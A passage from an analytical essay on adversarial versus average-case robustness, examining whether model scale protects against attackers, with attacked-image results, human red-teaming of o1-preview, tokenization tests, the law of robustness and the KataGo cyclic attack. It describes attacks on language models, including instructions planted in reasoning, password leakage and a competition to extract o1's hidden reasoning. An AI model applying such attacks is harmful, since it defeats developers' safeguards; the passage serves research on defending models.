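How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. If the goal is to steal a password, the attack succeeds if the password appears even once in the visible reasoning. If the goal is to change the final answer, a planted instruction that appears in the reasoning may do no harm, since the model could be repeating it to reject it. Tools make the problem more serious because a model may act before it finishes reasoning. In a simulation with tools, one model's resistance to unsafe actions fell from 100% to about 87% as the reasoning limit rose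 from 100 to 8,000 tokens.

### Reasoning about attacked pictures

Reasoning is a much less effective defense when the attack is in a picture. Zaremba and colleagues tested a multimodal version of o1 on two image sets described as adversarial. One was ImageNet-A, where better scores mostly reflect better classification of difficult photographs. The other was Attack-Bard, which contains 200 pictures altered by up to 16/255 to fool other models. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that more reasoning lowered the attack success rate on Attack-Bard only from 46% to 39%. The pictures weren't designed to fool o1, so a direct attack would probably have succeeded more often.

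McDonald and colleagues suspected that reasoning can't help much if the attack has already corrupted the model's internal description of the picture. They compared three versions of LLaVA. The first uses an ordinary CLIP encoder, and the second uses a CLIP encoder fine-tuned with FARE, the short form of adversarial training described earlier. The third, Δ²LLaVA, comes from *Double Visual Defense* (2025), which adversarially trained the encoder on web-scale data and then the whole system. In that paper, using an ordinary CLIP encoder in the second stage produced a "completely crashed model".

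The table shows accuracy on Attack-Bard when the models answered directly and when they first wrote out their reasoning. It also includes two much larger systems without such protection. The LLaVA models chose from 30 labels and the larger models from 1,000, so the two groups' scores are not comparable.

| Model | Original pictures, direct | Original pictures, reasoning | Attacked pictures, direct | Attacked pictures, reasoning |
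|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with ordinary CLIP | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| LLaVA with FARE | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Δ²LLaVA | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0% | 67.5% | 13.0% | 18.0% |

The two largest models lost more than half their accuracy on adversarial images made to attack other models, and reasoning recovered little of it. The 72-billion-parameter model fell from 57% to 13% when it answered without reasoning. The much smaller Δ²LLaVA lost no accuracy.

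The evidence that reasoning helps protected models more is weaker. McDonald and colleagues report statistically significant gains on attacked pictures for the two protected models and not for the other three. But ordinary LLaVA gained 6.5 points, compared with 9.5 and 11 for the protected versions. With 200 pictures, these gains are too close to establish that the protected models benefited more.

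Direct attacks on the three LLaVA models showed a clearer contrast. The attacker tried to make the model misreport an object's colour, shape or texture, while the prompt repeated the correct description up to five times. Repetition is a crude way to add computation, but it can be used on models that have not learned to reason at length. At a budget of 64/255, five repetitions raised the average number of attack steps needed from 6.2 to 7.4 for ordinary LLaVA and from 25.4 to 63.2 for Δ²LLaVA. At 16/255, the attack never succeeded against Δ²LLaVA within 100 steps.

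The number of attack steps doesn't measure worst-case robustness, as the earlier comparison of CLIP with XCiT-L12 showed, and a longer attack might have succeeded at 16/255 too. A budget of 64/255 is a quarter of the full brightness range. To make Δ²LLaVA describe a football as a cube, the attacker had to make the ball more cube-shaped, much as attacks on the best CIFAR-10 network sometimes changed what a picture showed. Ordinary LLaVA gave the wrong answer after noise-like changes that left the ball round.

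In a final experiment, McDonald and colleagues tested InternVL 3.5, a 20-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length. Thousands of tokens of reasoning about each Attack-Bard picture helped little until they fine-tuned the model's image encoder with FARE, after which accuracy rose significantly with more reasoning. Extra computation seems to build on the image encoder's existing robustness rather than replace it.

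### People as attackers

Automatic attacks may miss failures that a person would find. Zaremba and colleagues had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The testers continued until they had 20 successful prompts for each level.

They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between took 15.6 to 16.8 attempts, with no steady trend. The researchers also tried each successful prompt at the other four levels. These reused prompts worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

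Doubling the number of attempts an attacker needs helps if a company limits how often people can try or watches for repeated failures. But by a worst-case standard, the model failed at every level, because the testers always found prompts that worked. The drop from 36% to 19% comes from reused prompts, so it measures robustness to a fixed set of inputs.

Wu and colleagues cite a public competition in which participants tried to make o1-preview and o1-mini reveal their hidden reasoning. They succeeded at least ten times against each model in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Hiding the reasoning therefore lowers the risk that Wu and colleagues found with visible reasoning, but doesn't remove it.

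None of the experiments in this section includes the leading models of late 2026, which are far ahead of the o1 models. Even a very low attack success rate for one of these newer models would not show that scale was responsible, because companies usually change a model's size, training data, safety training and surrounding filters from one release to the next. Isolating the effect of size would require comparing models that differ only in size, as Howe and colleagues did with Pythia, and attacking each one anew.

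### A size trend under random changes

*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, July 2026) reported that size helped more consistently, but on a different kind of test. A language model normally splits each text into tokens in one standard way. For example, it might split "timetable" into "time" and "table", even if its vocabulary also allows "tim", "eta" and "ble". Ghosh and Jyothi replaced the standard split with one chosen at random from all the valid ones. The letters stayed the same, so a person reading the text would see no change.

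The study tested three models on six tasks in 27 languages. With random splits, Llama-3.1-8B lost an average of 23.8% of its normal score, Qwen3-8B lost 11.4%, and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9%. The main finding was that the loss varied greatly between languages. A smaller experiment compared three sizes of Qwen3.

| Task | Loss, 4 billion parameters | Loss, 8 billion | Loss, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
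| Mathematical word problems (MGSM) | 21.1% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| Questions about a passage (MLQA) | 14.6% | 12.0% | 10.8% |
| General knowledge (Global-MMLU-Lite) | Not usable | 9.0% | 7.5% |
| Science questions (Multi-ARC) | Not usable | 8.5% | 7.2% |

The smallest model often failed to follow the instructions on the two multiple-choice tasks, and its scores there rose when the splits were random. In the other results, the drop in score shrank with every increase in model size.

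Some of this improvement may come from higher ordinary accuracy. On MLQA, the normal score rose from 47.6% for the smallest model to 65.3% for the largest. All three models lost roughly seven percentage points, which is a smaller share of a higher score. The mathematical problems are better evidence because normal scores on them stayed between 44% and 46% while the loss fell by almost five points.

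This is average-case robustness, because Ghosh and Jyothi drew the splits at random and averaged the results over five draws. A larger model could do better on almost all splits and still fail on a few that an attacker could find. Testing whether the larger Qwen3 models are also more robust in the worst case would require searching for the most damaging split of each question, separately for each of the three model sizes.

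## The argument that scale brings robustness, premise by premise

One argument that scale will protect models from attackers goes like this:

1. Larger models trained on more data do better under distribution shift.
2. A model that does better under distribution shift is more robust.
3. Therefore scale makes models more robust, including against attackers.

CLIP's results support the first premise, at least when the extra data covers more kinds of pictures. The second is true by definition if "robust" means average-case robustness. But the conclusion is about attackers, so "robust" there has to mean worst-case robustness. This is equivocation, and the argument seems to work only if the reader misses the change in meaning.

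### What would make the argument valid

If "robust" means average-case robustness throughout, the argument is valid, but it supports no conclusion about attackers. Its conclusion is only that larger models do better on inputs such as sketches and odd photographs.

If "robust" means worst-case robustness throughout the argument, the first premise must also cover attacks, since an attack is a distribution shift computed for each model. The premise then assumes what the argument was supposed to prove. It is also false for CLIP, whose small and large versions all fall to about 0% accuracy under attacks of size 2/255.

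Someone could keep both meanings and add the premise that whatever lowers a model's error under natural shifts also lowers its error under attack. The conclusion would then follow, but the premise is false as a general rule. Across the ImageNet models that Taori and colleagues compared, the correlation between the two kinds of robustness was −0.05. A weaker premise, that the two usually improve together, doesn't fit that figure either. A model's errors under random noise are more closely linked to its errors under attack, but no feasible noise test could show that a model is safe from attack.

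The better versions of the argument leave out distribution shift and look for another route from scale to resistance against attack.

### The law of robustness

The most rigorous of these versions starts from a theorem by Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. It concerns a function's Lipschitz constant, Lip(f), which is the smallest number for which

|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ Lip(f) · ‖x − z‖

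holds for every pair of inputs x and z. If the constant is small, no small change to the input can change the output much.

Suppose f returns +1 when it is certain a picture shows a dog, −1 when it is certain the picture shows a cat, and switches its answer when the output crosses 0. Suppose also that a picture of medium brightness, treated as a list of numbers, is rescaled to have length 1. Changing every original colour value by 2/255 then moves the rescaled picture by about 0.016. To overturn an answer of +1, an attacker must lower the output by 1 within that distance, which is impossible if f's Lipschitz constant is below about 64.

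The theorem is about fitting noisy data. There are n training examples, each a list of d numbers with a label between −1 and 1, and the labels contain some randomness with variance σ² that nobody could predict from the inputs. The model has p parameters. If its average squared error on the training examples is at most σ² − ε, it has memorised some of the noise, and with high probability

Lip(f) ≥ C · (ε/σ) · √(nd/p)

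where C stands for constants and logarithmic factors. (Here ε is the amount by which the error falls below the noise level, not a perturbation budget.)

With a million examples (n) of 1,000 numbers each (d) and 10 million parameters (p), the square root of nd/p is 10. With a billion parameters, it falls to 1. A model needs roughly n parameters to fit n labels, and roughly nd to fit them smoothly.

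The proof first bounds the chance that a single function with Lipschitz constant L fits n random labels of +1 and −1. Bubeck and Sellke assume that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a slowly changing function takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. Such a function can't often be near both +1 and −1, so its chance of fitting all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). The chance that at least one of N such functions fits them is at most N times as large. A model with p parameters behaves roughly like a collection of e^p functions, so its chance is at most about e^(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless L is at least about √(nd/p).

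Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with earlier experiments on the MNIST handwritten digits. The dataset has 60,000 training images, which they guess vary in only 15 to 150 dimensions, so nd, the number of parameters the law requires, is between 1 and 10 million. In the experiments, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. The law's estimate is too high for the jump to 90% and about right for reaching 95%.

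For ImageNet, they estimate that a robust model needs at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the networks trained for robustness at the time had 100 million to 1 billion. They say this raises the "tantalizing possibility" that robust ImageNet models don't exist yet only because networks are too small.

Bubeck and Sellke describe this discussion as highly speculative, and their ImageNet figure is very uncertain. They assume that the images vary in a few thousand dimensions, but they also cite an estimate of about 40, which they give a reason to think may be too low for this purpose. With 40 dimensions and their count of 14 million images, nd is 560 million, and existing networks already had that many parameters. Most ImageNet classifiers also train on 1.28 million images, not 14 million, which lowers the figure by a further factor of 11.

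### Necessary under its assumptions, but not sufficient

The law gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. Adding parameters reduces this bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find a function whose Lipschitz constant is close to it.

Bubeck and Sellke show that a smooth fit exists with about nd parameters. Their example stores every training input and puts a smooth bump of the right height around each one. For inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, this function fits every label and has a small Lipschitz constant. But a new input almost certainly falls outside every bump, so the function returns 0 for it. Attackers can barely change the function's output, even though it doesn't generalize to new inputs.

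Whether a large model comes close to the floor depends on the type of model, as Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) show in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*. They measured how much the output changes when an attacker moves a test input by a fixed fraction of its length. For random-features models, which are two-layer networks that train only their second layer, this sensitivity grows at least as fast as the sixth root of the number of training examples. Extra parameters don't prevent this, even when there are enough of them to satisfy the law. (The result needs high-dimensional data and covers many, but not all, of the functions that such networks apply inside each unit.)

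Bombari and colleagues also studied the neural tangent kernel, a simplified model of how an ordinary two-layer network trains. With a symmetric activation function, the model's sensitivity is about √(nd/p), which matches the floor, so having enough parameters is sufficient as well as necessary for this model. A developer who adds parameters to a real network therefore needs to know which of the two models the network resembles, and can't learn this from the law.

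Bombari and colleagues found both meanings of robustness in this theoretical literature too. They don't compare their results directly with those of an earlier analysis of the neural tangent kernel, because it averaged over random changes to the input, which they call a weaker notion of "average robustness".

The law also relates smoothness to error on the training examples, whereas robust accuracy is measured on new ones. Bubeck and Sellke call the connection between the two a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of it by showing that a smooth model that fits noisy labels too closely must do worse on attacked new examples than on attacked training examples. Suppose the noise has variance 0.25, the model's training error is 0.09, and an attack can change its output by at most 0.1. Its error on attacked training examples is then at most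 (0.3 + 0.1)² = 0.16, but its error on attacked new examples is at least 0.25, because no model can get its error on new examples below the noise variance.

Even the claim that size is necessary depends on the assumptions. Bubeck and Sellke note that a developer might avoid the law by stopping training before the model fits the noise. The law also depends heavily on isoperimetry. More and colleagues cite an extension to any bounded data, where the floor grows only as n^(1/d). For 1.28 million images of 150,528 numbers each, n^(1/d) is 1.0001, so without isoperimetry the law is almost uninformative for images.

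The constants are also weak. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) gives a version of the theorem with explicit constants, including a factor of 1/512 in the lower bound. Applied to MNIST with the most favourable values and all 784 pixels, the bound rules out a Lipschitz constant of 1 only for models with fewer than about 180 parameters. Better constants may be possible, but estimates in the billions rely on the form √(nd/p), not on anything proved about a network of a given size.

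The original theorem is about predicting numbers, and *The Price of Robustness* (2026) proves a version for classifiers. Like the original, it shows that about nd parameters are necessary, but it doesn't claim that they are enough.

### Barak and gwern on whether the problem goes away

The law came up in an informal debate that includes most of the arguments on both sides. In November 2022, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman published the essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* on the forum LessWrong. In the comments, Barak mentioned that even powerful game-playing programs lose to simple adversarial strategies. The pseudonymous writer gwern doubted the Go research that Barak had cited. Barak answered that adversarial robustness is much harder to achieve than ordinary robustness, and that scaling alone doesn't remove the problem.

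"I don't think we know that," gwern replied. The Go program was small, with about 10 million parameters by gwern's guess, and the little research on how adversarial robustness changes with scale suggested that it improves. According to the isoperimetry theory, gwern added, scaling far beyond current models "will be sufficient (and may be necessary)".

This gets the theorem backwards. Bubeck and Sellke prove, under their assumptions, that size is necessary, while gwern presents this as a possibility. They don't prove that size is sufficient.

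Barak replied with plots of the accuracy of many ImageNet models. Under natural shifts, models trained with more data tended to score above the usual trend line. The two CLIP models he cited scored about 53% and 55% under these shifts, compared with standard accuracies of about 60% and 63%. Under adversarial changes, models trained with more data mostly did worse than expected, while adversarial training helped much more. Barak concluded that natural and adversarial shifts are different, and that size alone would not remove the problem.

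The plots are good evidence for the difference between the two kinds of shift, and the attacks on CLIP described earlier are consistent with them. The plots are weaker evidence about model size, because they show the effect of more data, while gwern was talking about larger models. Barak noticed this and added that, to a first approximation, "more model" and "more data" should have similar effects.

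gwern was right that the evidence on scale was thin in 2022. There is more now, including the experiments in which Howe and colleagues found that larger language models were not consistently harder to attack without safety training.

### Are more data and more parameters interchangeable?

The floor in the law of robustness is proportional to √(nd/p), so more parameters lower it and more training examples raise it. If a developer uses 100 times more data and a network ten times larger, the floor rises by a factor of about 3.2. Under the theory that gwern cited, models trained on more data could do worse under attack even if larger models do better, so Barak's plots don't refute gwern's claim.

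This doesn't mean that extra data harms robustness in practice. The floor applies only to models that fit their training data below the noise level, and a model trained once on billions of web pictures may never do that. More and colleagues also cite earlier theoretical work showing that learning to resist attacks can require far more labelled examples than ordinary learning. The law treats each example only as one more noisy label to fit, and leaves out what the model learns from it about the task.

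Barak's approximation works better for adversarial training. In the formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to CIFAR-10 results, more parameters and more data both reduce the loss. But neither can replace the other indefinitely, because each reduces a different part of the loss.

*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on gwern's website, proposes training extremely large networks on small, diverse and heavily filtered datasets instead of scaling everything together. If the idea is right, according to the essay, the resulting language models would "be immune to adversarial attacks". The proposal fits the law, since making p large and n small lowers the floor. But the proposal is a conjecture, and the law gives no reason to expect immunity.

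### Failed defences for small models

gwern had a second argument. Researchers have published an enormous number of defences, and attackers have broken nearly all of them within a year or two. Perhaps the task is impossible for small networks, in which case years of failure say nothing about what a much larger network could do.

The last step is correct, and it's a fair reply to anyone who treats the broken defences as proof that robustness is unattainable. The law of robustness suggests why small networks might fail. But as Barak pointed out, the failure of small models is no evidence that size alone would make larger ones succeed. We would expect these defences to break whether or not large networks can be protected. Showing that large networks can be protected requires attacking them and reporting the results.

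Gwern's summary of the history is also bleaker than the record. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training gives fairly small networks partial protection that has survived strong attacks, while larger versions of CLIP without such training scored zero under attack. The tasks differ, but these results suggest that small size isn't the whole explanation for failure.

### Would a superintelligent system make such mistakes?

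A third argument is that a true superintelligence would not be fooled by small changes to pixels, so making AI more intelligent through scaling will automatically solve the problem of adversarial robustness. Ren and colleagues include this argument in a list of "dubious" ones on the subject.

The first half is plausible. People are almost unaffected by changes of two brightness levels, so it is possible to see well without this weakness, and it would be odd for a system that surpassed people at everything to have it. But if resisting such changes is part of what "superintelligence" means, proponents of the argument can't also assume that scaling produces superintelligence without first showing that scaling removes the weakness, which is the point in dispute. Scaling could produce a system that is better than people at mathematics, programming and ordinary image recognition but still fails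 on altered pictures.

Ren and colleagues also list counterarguments. One is that optical illusions fool people, so intelligence doesn't guarantee robustness. That is true, but illusions are a poor comparison for attacks on CLIP, because they rarely make someone mistake a dog for an omelette. Another is that attackers also become more capable, and so can find more weaknesses. This is a more serious objection to the argument from superintelligence, in which a future defender faces today's attacks. Even a system unaffected by every change of 2/255 might fail against an attack that only an equally capable attacker would think of.

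A related argument in the same list starts from the claim that an adversarially robust model must have better internal representations and therefore generalise better. Even if that were true, it wouldn't follow that a model that generalises better is adversarially robust.

Ren and colleagues don't think verbal arguments can settle the question either way, and they recommend measuring instead. The recommendation is sound, although their own figures don't settle the question either, for the reasons given earlier.

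### Superhuman Go programs

The game of Go allows a more direct test of whether great skill rules out simple mistakes. KataGo, an open-source program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human player. It combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, and searching more moves makes it play better.

*Beyond the Board* summarises attempts to attack KataGo and then to defend it. The researchers trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. An early version, which gwern had doubted in 2022, tricked KataGo into passing at the wrong time. After the researchers fixed that weakness, they found the cyclic attack, in which the attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones and then surrounds it. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late. The attack won 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, and a person could learn to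 use it without a computer's help.

The attacking program isn't simply a better Go player, since it won only 6.1% of its games against LeelaZero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These low scores don't show that the other programs are safe, because the attacker had trained only against KataGo. They measure how well the attack transfers, as did the test in which pictures built against a ResNet barely affected CLIP.

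Self-play didn't prevent this because KataGo's training opponent, though it played to win, was a copy of KataGo with the same weakness, so neither side learned to exploit it. KataGo's average results against strong players didn't reveal the weakness either, because strong players don't normally build towards such positions. More search isn't a complete answer. In theory, an unlimited search would find the correct move, but a real program has to stop searching at some point.

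The researchers then tested three defences. The first added positions from the cyclic attack to KataGo's training data. The second repeatedly trained a new attacker and then trained KataGo against it. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness. Some of these defences helped against known attacks. But the researchers could train new attackers with fairly little compute, and these reliably beat all three defended programs by causing blunders that a human player would not make.

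KataGo's failure disproves the general claim that a system with superhuman average skill no longer makes mistakes that people would avoid. It is much weaker evidence about scale, because KataGo's network is tiny by the standards of language models. Barak's objection that parameter counts in Go and in language can't be compared directly is fair, but it weakens both sides' arguments. If a small network is enough for superhuman Go, nobody can infer from KataGo's failure what a network a thousand times larger would do, or assume that it would be safe. To find out, researchers would have to train Go networks of very different sizes and a new attacker against each one.

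### The opposite mistake

CLIP's gains under distribution shift are real, even though attacks can reduce its accuracy to 0%. Its large lead over a ResNet-101 on ObjectNet was measured on pictures that nobody had altered, so the attacks don't change that result. Inferring from the attacks that the gains were never real is the same equivocation in the other direction, because it moves from "not robust to attacks" to "not robust", and then to "no better on unusual photographs".

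How much each measure matters depends on who supplies the inputs. A museum that uses CLIP to sort its own photographs of sculptures and paintings benefits from CLIP's accuracy on renditions and has little reason to fear an attacker. A website that uses CLIP to block banned pictures faces people who will keep altering a picture until it gets through, and a high score on ImageNet-R doesn't protect the website against them. The website still needs good average-case accuracy, because most of its users aren't attackers and their pictures vary widely.

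Dismissing average-case robustness can also lead to bad decisions. Someone who maps farmland using satellite images from a trusted source would lose most of CLIP's usefulness by switching to the version hardened with FARE at 4/255, and would gain protection against an attack that nobody is likely to attempt. A Go player who studies with KataGo still gets excellent advice about ordinary positions, even though an opponent who knows the cyclic attack can beat KataGo.
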